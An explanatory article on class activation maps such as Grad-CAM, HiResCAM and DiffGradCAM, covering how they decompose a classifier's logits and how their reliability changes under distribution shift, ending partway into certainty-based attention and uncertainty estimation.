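# Class activation maps and certainty-based attention under distribution shift

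## What class activation maps show and what distribution shift changes

A class activation map (CAM) is a heatmap laid over an image to show which regions raised an image classifier's score for one class. For the class "dog", regions that raised the score appear in warm colors and the rest in cool colors. The name comes from *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) and now covers a family of methods, of which Grad-CAM is probably the best known.

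Class activation maps become harder to interpret under distribution shift, which is any difference between the labelled images a model was trained on (the source data) and the images it is later applied to (the target data). Target images often have no labels, so nobody can check whether a prediction is correct before interpreting its map.

### From pixels to a class

Most of these classifiers are convolutional neural networks. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives an example of a kernel with two weights, 1 and −1, which subtracts each pixel's right-hand neighbour from it. The result is zero where the two pixels match and non-zero at a vertical edge.

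The output is a grid called a feature map, which records where in the image the pattern occurs. A layer has many kernels, so it produces a stack of feature maps, which the next layer takes as input. Training sets all the weights. Early kernels tend to respond to edges and textures, while later ones can respond to something as specific as a dog's face, as Zhou and colleagues found in one of their networks.

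In a typical network, the grids shrink from layer to layer, and each cell depends on a larger part of the image, called its receptive field. After two layers of 2×2 kernels, one cell depends on nine pixels. ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, turns a 224×224-pixel image into final feature maps of 7×7 cells, so each cell corresponds to a 32×32-pixel block.

The network then averages each final feature map over its cells, which leaves one number per pattern. For each class, it multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds the results to get the class's logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. The probabilities always sum to one over the classes the network was trained on, whatever the image contains. They depend only on the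 differences between logits, so adding 3 to every logit doesn't change them.

Averaging discards position, but the feature maps still contain it before that step, because a cell in the top left of a feature map depends on pixels centred on the top left of the image. Applying the class weights to the feature maps before averaging gives a 7×7 grid of how much each cell contributed to the logit. This grid is the class activation map. Software then stretches its 49 numbers smoothly over the image's 50,176 pixels, so the result looks far more detailed than it is. A cell's receptive field also usually extends well past its own block of the image, so a highlighted patch means that something in or around it contributed to the logit.

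The coarseness makes localization measurably worse. When Zhou and colleagues modified GoogLeNet, another standard network, so that its last grid was 14×14 instead of 7×7, its error at locating objects with a single guess fell from 60.1% to 56.4%, but its error at naming them rose from 31.9% to 35.0%.

### What people use the maps for

Class activation maps were first used to locate objects. Labelling an image with one word takes less work than drawing a box around every object in it. Zhou and colleagues trained a network only on such labels, kept the part of each map above 20% of its maximum, and drew a box around the largest connected patch. On a standard test of photographs in 1,000 categories, a version with extra rules for choosing boxes had an error of 37.1% when allowed five guesses, compared with 34.2% for AlexNet, an older network trained on hand-drawn boxes. On photographs of 200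 bird species, the method put an acceptable box around the bird in 41% of images, compared with 5.5% by chance.

In medicine, the maps serve as a check on a diagnosis. *XAI-Guided Analysis of Residual Networks for Interpretable Pneumonia Detection* (2025) overlays Grad-CAM heatmaps on children's chest X-rays so that a clinician can see which regions support a "pneumonia" prediction. Pathology researchers use the same method to locate metastases on tissue slides, though *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that it can highlight background or imaging artifacts. A more ambitious idea is to use the maps to flag classifier errors. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) examines this idea with two classifiers and three chest X-ray datasets.

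Developers also use class activation maps to look for shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the source data but aren't part of what the label means. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) used such maps to find that a classifier of doctors and nurses relied on faces and hairstyles.

### Four kinds of shift

Researchers classify distribution shifts by what they assume stays fixed, because "the data changed" is too vague to reason with. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme example in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. The images stay the same, but every previously correct prediction becomes wrong, and the change can't be detected from unlabelled data. Below, x is the image and y its correct label.

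In covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(x), changes, but the rule connecting an image to its label, P(y|x), does not. This happens when a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs is tested on cartoons of them. A new scanner in a hospital can have a similar effect. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) creates this kind of shift by applying 15 corruptions, such as fog, motion blur and JPEG compression, at five strengths each, to photographs whose labels stay the same.

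Under label shift, the class frequencies P(y) change but the distribution of images within each class, P(x|y), stays fixed. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) gives the example of a pneumonia outbreak, when a larger share of chest X-rays show pneumonia but the disease looks the same as before. This is the most benign kind of shift for reading class activation maps, because a map depends only on the model and the image, so a given X-ray gets the same map before and during the outbreak. However, someone who averages maps over each month's patients could mistake a new mix of patients for a change in the evidence the model uses.

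It helps to know which kind of shift has occurred, but a model's predictions alone are a poor guide. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of detecting shift without labels. Comparing the distribution of a model's outputs worked well for detecting changes in class frequencies. But with 250 mammography exams, this method detected only 25% of scanner changes, while comparing features extracted from the images detected at least 80%, unless the network extracting them was untrained.

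**A cue that no longer predicts the label.** A common task on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, is to classify whether a person's hair is blond. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains that models typically learn to use gender as a cue because the dataset contains very few blond men. The cue fails when such a model is shown many blond men. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) describes this kind of shift as one where the label and cue are correlated in the source data but uncorrelated in the target data. The task is ill-defined unless the training data contains at least a few exceptions to the correlation. If every square in the training set is red and every red thing is a square, no amount of such data can determine whether the label means "square" or "red", and calling either one the wrong evidence requires knowledge from outside the data.

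**New classes.** *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs that is shown a fox. The other three examples each have a correct label among the classifier's options, since a cartoon dog is still a dog, an X-ray still shows pneumonia or does not, and a blond man is still blond. The fox has no such label, but softmax will still divide its probability between "cat" and "dog", and software can still draw a "dog" map. That map may explain well why the fox scored as a dog, but it cannot show evidence for the correct answer because the classifier has no "fox" class.

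Terms for distribution shift vary between sources. Tamang and colleagues call the arrival of new classes semantic or concept shift, while *Dive into Deep Learning* uses "concept shift" only for changes in what labels mean, such as regional differences in American names for soft drinks. "Out-of-distribution" (OOD) can mean any input unlike the source data or, in some papers, only an input from a new class.

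### Faithful, plausible and class-discriminative

A class activation map used to locate a bird should cover the bird, while one used to find shortcuts should cover whatever the network used, whether or not that was the bird. A map can meet either standard without meeting the other.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an essay about language models, distinguishes faithful explanations from plausible ones. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines faithfulness more concretely for heatmaps, requiring the map to mark all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. A map can be faithful even if the model was wrong to use those regions. For a heatmap, plausibility mostly means covering what a person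 would expect, such as the object an annotator outlined.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement, human labels and usefulness cannot test an explanation's faithfulness. To show why usefulness is not a test, they imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to spot the model's errors from the highlights, which would reveal nothing about how the model works. Similarly, heatmaps that flag a classifier's mistakes at a new hospital may not show how the classifier works.

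The third term is "class-discriminative". Selvaraju and colleagues use it for a visualisation method whose "cat" map, for a photograph of a cat and a dog, covers the cat and not the dog. Some older methods give nearly the same visualisation for "cat" and "dog". Applied to evidence, the term means image content that raises the score for one class relative to competing classes. In one of Zhou and colleagues' photographs, the map for "dome" covers the round upper part of a building and the map for "palace" covers the flat lower part.

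### The cow on the beach

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave a commercial image-recognition service photographs of cows. It labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence, but its top five labels for cows on a beach included "water", "beach" and "seashore" and not "cow". The paper includes these labels but no heatmaps, so the example that follows is constructed.

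Suppose we train a classifier with two classes, cow and camel, on images of cows on grass and camels on sand. We then give it an image of a cow on a beach. The numbers below are invented and show how much each region adds to each logit.

| Region | Added to "cow" | Added to "camel" | Camel minus cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow's body | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Sand | 0 | 5 | +5 |
| Sky | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total (logit) | 5 | 9 | +4 |

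A lead of 4 gives "camel" a probability of 98%. The camel map is brightest on the sand, and it is faithful because the sand produced the score. It is also implausible, because anyone asked to mark the evidence in this photograph would outline the animal. In this case, the implausible map correctly shows a flaw in the model.

A different heatmap that covers the cow's body would be plausible but unfaithful. It would match an annotator's outline almost perfectly and hide the problem. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this combination may be the worst case when someone has to act on the explanation, and give the example of a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending.

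The camel map correctly shows the sky at more than half the strength of the sand, since the sky did raise the camel logit. But the sky raised the cow logit by the same amount, so it had no effect on the choice between the two classes. A map computed from a single class's logit cannot distinguish this kind of evidence from class-discriminative evidence such as the sand.

The photograph also shows how the kinds of shift overlap. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2025) counts a new background as changed appearance. If the model had been using the background to predict the label, it is also a cue that no longer predicts that label. Error rates alone do not distinguish these kinds of shift. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on images from motion-triggered wildlife cameras, and its error rose from 19% at the locations it had trained on to 41%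 at new ones. The overall mix of species was similar, so changed class frequencies probably do not explain the increase. Error still rose from 8% to 20% when they trained and tested on images cropped to the animal, so reliance on the background is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

A map seems well suited to finding out what did happen, provided it still works on the new images, which is not guaranteed. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that faithfulness is a matter of degree and that a method can be faithful in some parts of the input space but not others. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes one such failure in a different kind of explanation, which uses a separately trained tool to break a network's internal activity into components. Under shift, that activity moves into directions the tool never learned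 to reconstruct. Class activation maps use no separately trained tool, so this result does not carry over directly, and separate evidence is needed to show whether they degrade.

Suppose a classifier's maps highlight the animals in the source data but the background in the target data. Although its weights are unchanged, the classifier may be using different evidence, because different images produce different feature maps. Or it may be using the animals as before, while the maps no longer highlight them. Retraining the model makes sense only in the first case.

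## Computing the map for an unlabelled target image

Computing a class activation map requires a network's activations, a set of weights and a choice of class. In the most common networks, the weights are the same for every image, so if a map changes under distribution shift, the activations or the class must have changed. In other networks, and in some variants of the method, the weights also depend on the image.

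### The map as a breakdown of the logit

Suppose a network ends in average pooling and one linear layer, as ResNet-50 does. Let A(k, i) be the activation of feature map k at cell i, and let n be the number of cells, which is 49 for a 7×7 grid. (Another name for a feature map is a channel.) Let w(k, c) be the weight connecting channel k to class c, and b(c) the class's bias, a constant that the network adds whatever the image contains. Then:

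logit(c) = b(c) + Σₖ w(k, c) × (1/n) Σᵢ A(k, i)

The order of the two sums makes no difference to the total, so we can add up the channels first and the cells second:

logit(c) − b(c) = (1/n) Σᵢ M(c, i), where M(c, i) = Σₖ w(k, c) × A(k, i)

M is the class activation map of Zhou and colleagues. Its average over all cells equals the logit minus the bias. They set the bias to zero because it made little or no difference to accuracy, and they pooled by summing instead of averaging, so the cells of their maps add up to the logit.

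The average of the raw map plus the bias should equal the logit, which can be checked without labels. If the two differ, the software has probably read the wrong layer or altered the map.

The breakdown is exact but covers only the network's last step. It divides the logit among the cells of the final grid but doesn't explain the cells' activations, which depend on every earlier layer.

### Grad-CAM's weights

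Many networks don't end this way. AlexNet and VGG, two older designs, pass their final feature maps through several fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. To draw maps for these networks, Zhou and colleagues had to remove those layers and retrain. After this change, the share of misclassified images rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet.

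Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM to work without such surgery. It replaces the classifier weights with gradients. The gradient of a logit with respect to an activation is the rate at which the logit rises as that activation rises slightly. Grad-CAM averages this gradient over the cells of each channel and uses the average as the channel's weight:

α(k, c) = (1/n) Σᵢ ∂logit(c)/∂A(k, i)

Grad-CAM(c, i) = ReLU(Σₖ α(k, c) × A(k, i))

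The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone.

In a network with average pooling and a linear layer, raising the activation at any cell by 1 raises the channel's average by 1/n and the logit by w(k, c)/n, so the average gradient is also w(k, c)/n. Grad-CAM's weights are therefore the classifier weights divided by n, a constant that disappears when the software scales the map for display. Selvaraju and colleagues prove this in an appendix.

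That weight does not depend on the image, so a photograph of a dog, a cartoon of a dog and a fox all get the same channel weights for "dog". Any difference between their "dog" maps comes from the activations. Some methods detect out-of-distribution inputs by their abnormal gradients, but at this layer of this kind of network, a logit's gradient is the same for every input.

### A map that moves to the background

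In an example with invented numbers, a network has two channels on a 2×2 grid, and both biases are zero. Channel 1 responds to objects and channel 2 to backgrounds. Class a has weights of 1 and 0.5 on the two channels, and class b has weights of 0.2 and 0.9.

In a source image, the cell containing the object has an activation of 4 in channel 1, and a background cell has an activation of 2 in channel 2. All other activations are zero. In a target image, the object's activation drops to 1 and the background's rises to 2.4.

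| | Object cell | Background cell | Average of the four cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, map for a | 4 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Source, map for b | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.65 |
| Source, a minus b | 3.2 | −0.8 | 0.60 |
| Target, map for a | 1 | 1.2 | 0.55 |
| Target, map for b | 0.2 | 2.16 | 0.59 |
| Target, a minus b | 0.8 | −0.96 | −0.04 |

The averages are the logits, so the network predicts a for the source image and narrowly predicts b for the target image. The peak of the map for a has also moved from the object to the background.

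The background adds more to b's logit than to a's, so it counts against a in the difference map (−0.96), while the object still counts for a (0.8). The map for a alone can make the background look like the best evidence for a, because it accurately shows what contributes to a's logit but not what decided the prediction.

The move to the background is also misleading about what changed. Class a's lead over b fell by 0.64, from 0.60 to −0.04. The object cell, where the map for a became dimmer, accounts for 0.60 of that fall, because its difference dropped by 2.4 and is averaged over four cells. The background accounts for the remaining 0.04.

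### Choosing a class without a label

When an image has no label, researchers usually compute the map for the class with the highest logit. When a labelled image is misclassified, they can also compute the map for the correct class to investigate why the model didn't predict it. Selvaraju and colleagues did this with VGG-16's mistakes, comparing the maps for the correct and predicted classes.

Using the predicted class makes before-and-after comparisons awkward. In the example, the predicted class is a for the source image and b for the target image, so the two maps differ both in the evidence the network uses and in the class being explained. Holding the class fixed at a avoids this, but then the target map explains a class that the network did not predict. It is better to draw the target maps for both classes, along with the difference between them.

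For networks with many classes, drawing maps for the few highest-scoring classes is a reasonable compromise. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, VGG-16's top prediction is correct for about 70% of images, and its top five predictions include the correct class for 89%. Both figures will usually be lower on target images, and the drop can't be measured without labels.

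A convincing map for a class is not evidence that the model gave that class a substantial probability. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. It gave "tiger cat" about 10⁻¹⁶ and "boxer" about 10⁻²⁰, so the logit for "boxer" was about 46 lower than the logit for "airliner". The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the dog and the cat accurately.

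Selvaraju and colleagues present this as a sign of Grad-CAM's robustness, and it does show that the last feature maps kept information about the animals. It is also a reason for caution when the image is unlabelled, because the two maps look like good explanations of dog and cat predictions that the network did not make.

### ReLU and scaling

After computing the raw map, most software applies ReLU and rescales the result to the range 0 to 1. These steps make the map easier to read, but they discard information that matters more under distribution shift.

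ReLU removes the cells that lower the class's logit. When Selvaraju and colleagues left it out, their maps' error in locating objects in ImageNet photographs rose from 59.65% to 74.98%, which is a good reason to use ReLU for finding objects. But a map after ReLU no longer averages to the logit, and it can't show that part of a target image lowered the logit. In the difference map above, ReLU would delete the −0.96 on the background, which is the reason b won. To recover this information, Selvaraju and colleagues suggest reversing the sign of the gradients, so that the map highlights regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class.

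Min-max scaling subtracts the map's lowest value and divides by its range:

scaled(i) = (M(i) − min) / (max − min)

Scaling always sets the brightest cell to 1. In the example, the map for class a peaks at 4 in the source image and 1.2 in the target image, but both peaks appear in the same deep red. If the target activations were ten times smaller still, at 0.1 and 0.24, the logits would be a negligible 0.055 and 0.059, but the scaled map would be identical. Scaling without ReLU can be even worse, because if every cell counts against the class, the map shows the cell that counts against it least as the strongest evidence for it.

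Rules for drawing boxes have the same problem. Selvaraju and colleagues keep the part of the map above 15% of its maximum. If the maximum is positive, some part of the map always exceeds that threshold, however small the maximum is.

Anyone comparing source and target maps can easily fix this by using one color scale for both, or by printing the raw peak and the logits next to each map. Some evidence suggests that the raw peak is informative. In one test, Selvaraju and colleagues drew maps for a network's top five classes and rejected any class whose map peaked below a threshold. A method scored a hit if it rejected a class that was absent from the image, or if its peak fell on an object of a class that was present. Grad-CAM scored 70.58%, against 60.30% for an older method. The test used ordinary photographs, though, and a threshold chosen on source data could reject far too many classes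 if a new camera weakens every activation.

### Grad-CAM++

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) designed *Grad-CAM++* to fix two complaints about Grad-CAM: that it misses some objects when an image contains several of the same class, and that it often covers only part of an object. Their argument starts from an imaginary image in which three channels detect patches of 15, 4 and 2 cells on an 80-cell grid, with the gradient assumed to be 1 wherever a channel is active and 0 elsewhere. Averaging the gradient over the grid gives the channels weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the small patches fade from the map.

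Grad-CAM++ changes the weights by ignoring negative gradients and multiplying each remaining gradient by its own coefficient before adding them up. The coefficients come from second and third derivatives of the exponential of the logit.

The complaint about small patches doesn't apply to a network with average pooling and a linear layer, because there the gradient is the same at every cell, active or not. What Grad-CAM++ does to such a network can be worked out from its formulas. Each coefficient becomes 1/(2 + w(k, c) × F(k)), where F(k) is the channel's average activation. Apart from a factor shared by all channels, the weight of a channel is then:

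w(k, c) / (2 + w(k, c) × F(k)) if w(k, c) is positive, and 0 otherwise

F(k) depends on the image, so the Grad-CAM++ channel weights do too. In the two-channel example, the background channel's weight for class a is always half the object channel's under CAM or Grad-CAM. Under Grad-CAM++, it is 0.67 times the object channel's weight in the source image and 0.49 times in the target image, even though the network's own weights are the same for both. The effect is small here, but it means that a change in a Grad-CAM++ map cannot be attributed to the activations and the class alone.

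When w(k, c) × F(k) is much smaller than 2, the weight is close to w(k, c)/2, which is Grad-CAM with the negative weights removed. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) also finds the two methods very nearly equivalent in practice, and criticizes the derivation of the coefficients as unclear and numerically unstable.

Removing negative weights makes errors harder to explain. If a cell contains one pattern that supports the class and another that opposes it equally, CAM gives the cell a zero, its true net effect on the logit, while Grad-CAM++ counts only the supporting pattern.

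Chattopadhyay and colleagues showed 13 people with no knowledge of the field pairs of maps for 250 images and asked which map better described the object. Grad-CAM++ got the equivalent of 110 votes, Grad-CAM got 56, and the rest were ties. The votes measure how plausible the maps look to people rather than how faithfully they reflect what the model used.

### When the weights depend on position

Some networks skip the pooling step and connect every cell of every channel to the output separately. A pattern can then raise the logit when it appears in one part of the image but have no effect in another. Grad-CAM still gives each channel a single weight, so it averages over these differences between positions, even though the network relies on them.

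Grad-CAM can highlight a cell that has no effect on the logit. Suppose there is one channel with two cells, both with an activation of 3, and the network multiplies the left cell by 2 and the right cell by 0. The logit is 6, all of it from the left cell. Grad-CAM averages the gradients 2 and 0 to get a weight of 1, so it gives both cells a value of 3 and puts half of its map on the right cell.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed skipping the average. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own cell and then adds up the channels:

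HiResCAM(c, i) = Σₖ ∂logit(c)/∂A(k, i) × A(k, i)

In the two-cell example this gives 6 and 0, which is correct. Draelos and Carin prove that if one linear layer follows the last convolutional layer, the network's logit is the sum of HiResCAM's cells plus the bias. If average pooling comes before the linear layer, the gradient doesn't vary between cells, and CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all give the same map after scaling. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets are built this way, so the choice between the three methods doesn't matter at their last convolutional layer.

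The proof doesn't extend to networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG. Between those layers, ReLU functions switch units on or off depending on the image. A gradient describes how the logit responds to small changes near one image, and multiplying it by the activations isn't guaranteed to recover what each cell contributed. A target image can also switch on a different set of units from any source image, which changes the weights as well as the activations.

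Earlier layers have finer grids, but they have the same problem in every network because nonlinear layers come after them. Selvaraju and colleagues also found that, in AlexNet and VGG-16, Grad-CAM's maps located a tiger cat progressively worse at earlier layers, which respond to more local patterns. The last convolutional layer of a network with average pooling is the safest place to compute a map, although its grid is the coarsest.

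To see how much the averaging matters, Draelos and Carin removed the pooling from ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 and tested the modified networks on 1,449 photographs of everyday objects. Grad-CAM's maps differed from the true contributions for all 20 classes, most of all for airplanes and birds. Crowd workers then compared 250 pairs of maps, and for most classes they judged the Grad-CAM map bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, they chose Grad-CAM as the more focused in 80% of answers and HiResCAM in 13%. The less faithful map therefore often looked more plausible, so people choosing between methods by eye would tend to choose the wrong one.

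Draelos and Carin also give chest CT examples in which HiResCAM highlighted the lungs for two lung findings, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM maps could have rejected a sound model in the belief that it used the wrong organ.

### Highlighting what the network cannot see

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the same weakness with networks designed to ignore part of the image. Because that part can't affect the output, any highlighting there is an error that can be identified without an annotator.

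They begin with a proof about a small network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each block, and one linear layer. They set the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the grid to zero and draw all the other weights at random, as before training. If the network has more than 20 filters (the kernels that produce the channels), the expected Grad-CAM value is positive at any cell whose patch of the image isn't completely black, including cells in the lower half, which can't affect the output. The lower bound on that value is proportional to the patch's overall brightness and grows roughly with the square root of the number of filters.

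The theorem proves only that Grad-CAM has no mechanism for blanking a region that the network ignores. Before training, a channel's average weight is as likely to be negative as positive, so the raw value of an ignored cell is as likely to be below zero as above it. The expected value is positive only because ReLU sets the negative values to zero and keeps the positive ones. Whether the lack of a blanking mechanism matters after training is an empirical question.

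Taimeskhanov and colleagues modified VGG-16 so that its last feature maps were 14×14, permanently zeroed the weights from the bottom nine rows of these maps to the first fully connected layer, and then trained the network on ImageNet. It classified 66.5% of test images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the zeroed weights, so it was still a realistic classifier.

The wall blocks nine of the 14 rows of cells, but the cells just above the wall have receptive fields that reach well below it. As a result, only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, have no influence.

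The team made two sets of 100 test images, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the dead zone. One set joined pieces of two photographs, and the other used AI-generated pictures of animals stacked on top of each other. For each map, they divided the magnitude of the values in the dead zone (the square root of the sum of their squares) by the magnitude of the whole map. A uniform map would score about 49%.

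| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| EigenCAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Grad-CAM put less weight on the dead zone than a uniform map would, but far more than zero, the correct amount. Grad-CAM++ did worse. EigenCAM, a variant that uses no class information, did no better than a uniform map. Four other methods in the CAM family scored between 18% and 33%.

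HiResCAM, which gets a perfect score, correctly gives zero to every cell behind the wall. But when the software stretches the 14×14 grid over the image, those cells cover 61% of the pixels, while the dead zone, where pixels can't affect the prediction, covers only 24%. The map therefore makes another 37% of the image look irrelevant, even though those pixels can affect the prediction through cells higher up. This error comes entirely from assuming that a cell represents the block of image beneath it.

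Every method in the CAM family assumes that each cell of the feature map corresponds to the pixels at the same position, and average pooling doesn't remove that assumption. Average pooling does prevent the network from ignoring one cell while using another, because each channel has the same weight everywhere. The Grad-CAM failures in this experiment are therefore a reason for caution with VGG-like networks but not with a standard ResNet, while the mismatch between cells and pixels is a reason for caution with both. With a VGG-like network, Grad-CAM could highlight the bright border in a new scanner's images and lead readers to blame it for an error it didn't cause.

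### Explaining the difference between logits

Even a map that breaks down a logit perfectly may be explaining the wrong number, since only the differences between logits affect the prediction.

In the two-channel example, adding 2 to both classes' weights on the background channel gives class a weights of 1 and 2.5 and class b weights of 0.2 and 2.9. Both logits rise by the same amount on every image, so the probabilities don't change. But the source map for a stays at 4 on the object and rises from 1 to 5 on the background, so it now peaks on the background instead of the object. The difference map is 3.2 on the object and −0.8 on the background both before and after the change.

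*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an attack that adds the same term to every logit. The term depends on the activations in one corner of the last feature maps. This strongly distorted the heatmaps computed from logits but didn't change those computed from probabilities.

Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, argue that the maps should explain differences in the first place. Their method is Grad-CAM with one substitution. Instead of the logit of class c, it takes gradients of that logit minus a summary of all the others. With two classes, the summary is simply the other logit. With more, they try three options:

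- the mean of the other logits
- the largest of the other logits
- a smooth compromise called log-sum-exp, which is the logarithm of the average of their exponentials

They tested these on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with four ordinary networks, scaling all maps from 0 to 1. The mean version was almost indistinguishable from Grad-CAM, with a mean squared difference below 0.001. The other two differed more. For ResNet-50, the mean squared difference from Grad-CAM was 0.086 for the largest-rival version (a typical gap of about 0.3) and 0.066 for log-sum-exp.

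The near-match for the mean version is reassuring about ordinary networks. Standard training with softmax gives no incentive to raise or lower all the logits together, so a large map shared by every class is unlikely to appear unless someone adds it deliberately.

Piland and colleagues recommend the mean version, partly because it matches Grad-CAM on networks that nobody has tampered with. That seems an odd reason, given their argument that Grad-CAM explains the wrong quantity. The mean version compares a class with the average of 999 others, most of which were never likely predictions. In the earlier example of the cow on the beach, the sky added equally to "cow" and "camel". If the classifier had 1,000 classes and the sky added little to most of them, subtracting the mean would leave the sky in the camel map, while subtracting the "cow" logit would remove it. When two classes are nearly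 tied on a target image, the prediction depends on how the top class compares with the runner-up.

*Finer-CAM* (2025) makes this kind of comparison to distinguish classes that look alike. It suppresses features that the target class shares with similar classes. Users can adjust the strength of this suppression to highlight anything from the outline of the whole object to the details that distinguish it.

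Another route to the same place is to apply Grad-CAM to the probability instead of the logit. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves what this does. Before ReLU, and with p for probability and E for the ordinary Grad-CAM map of a class:

E(c, from probability) = p(c) × Σₖ p(k) × (E(c) − E(k)), summed over every class k other than c

So the map for a probability is already a weighted sum of difference maps, with more weight on likelier rival classes. In the two-channel example, the target map for class a becomes about 0.25 times the difference map, and only the object remains after ReLU.

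This is equivalent to DiffGradCAM's log-sum-exp version. The gradient of the probability equals the gradient of the log-sum-exp difference multiplied by p(c) × (1 − p(c)), which is the same number at every cell, so scaling makes the two maps identical. The same reasoning explains why *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) found, with few exceptions, no noticeable change when it replaced the probability with its logarithm.

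The factor p(c) × (1 − p(c)) makes probability-based maps very faint when the network is confident. It is 0.25 when two classes are tied at 50% each and about 0.02 when one class has 98%. Because a faint map may just reflect a confident prediction, raw peaks from these maps can't be compared between source and target images the way raw peaks from logit-based maps can.

Some direct evidence favors explaining probabilities rather than logits. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tests heatmaps on networks whose evidence is known in advance, and finds that CAM-family methods tend to do better when they explain probabilities.

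Piland and colleagues' strongest results come from a test of deliberate deception. They retrained each of the four networks for one epoch (one pass through the training data) so that its Grad-CAM maps would highlight the edges of the image, then measured how much each method's maps changed. For ResNet-50, the mean squared change was 0.232 for Grad-CAM and 0.057 for the mean version of DiffGradCAM. The mean version also changed less than Grad-CAM for DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3, but slightly more for ConvNeXt-Tiny (0.115 against 0.111). The method is therefore harder to fool than Grad-CAM on three of the four networks, but these results don't support the paper's stronger claim that it isn't susceptible to this kind of manipulation.

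When a classifier is applied to a new hospital's X-rays, the most useful map for understanding why it chose one diagnosis over another is the top class's map minus the runner-up's. This map should keep its negative cells, in a second color, because they show the evidence for the runner-up. Few people using a classifier this way need to worry that someone has rigged its maps.

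## Maps built from certainty, and what they are maps of

Grad-CAM takes the gradient of a logit, but the same arithmetic works for any number that a network computes from its feature maps. Some researchers replace the logit with a measure of a predictor's certainty. This produces a certainty map, a heatmap of the regions that make the predictor more certain. It looks like a class activation map, but it shows evidence for a class only if the certainty is about the class. For example, a predictor can be certain that a photograph came from a webcam without holding any information about what the photograph shows.

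This problem arises in certainty-based attention for domain adaptation (CADA), which Kurmi, Kumar and Namboodiri (2019) proposed in *Attending to Discriminative Certainty for Domain Adaptation*. CADA maps the certainty of a domain discriminator, a network that distinguishes source images from target images, and uses the map to guide a classifier's training.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. A photograph of a mug may be so blurred that it could equally show a bowl, and more training images won't help. To estimate this uncertainty, a network has an extra output that predicts the variance of its logits. Images aren't labelled with the correct variance, so the network learns it indirectly. During training, it adds random noise with the predicted variance to the logits many times and is scored on the average probability it gives the correct label.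 It learns a small variance for the kinds of image it usually classifies correctly, because noise lowers this average, and a larger variance for those it often gets confidently wrong, because noise sometimes moves the prediction towards the correct label.

Model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, comes from having too little data to determine the network's weights. Researchers usually estimate it with dropout, a training technique that switches off random units on every pass. Most software turns dropout off after training. If it stays on, each pass uses a slightly different network, and disagreement between passes indicates model uncertainty.

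Model uncertainty, unlike noise, should shrink as training data grows. Patro, Lunayach and Namboodiri (2020) checked this in *Uncertainty-CAM* with a model that answers questions about images. Its model uncertainty was 0.00044 after training on half the data, 0.00034 after three quarters and 0.00020 after all of it.

Predictive uncertainty combines the two kinds:

U = H(average probabilities) + average variance, where H(p) = −Σ p × ln(p)

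H is the entropy, which is 0 when one option has all the probability. With two options, it peaks at 0.69 when each has 50%.

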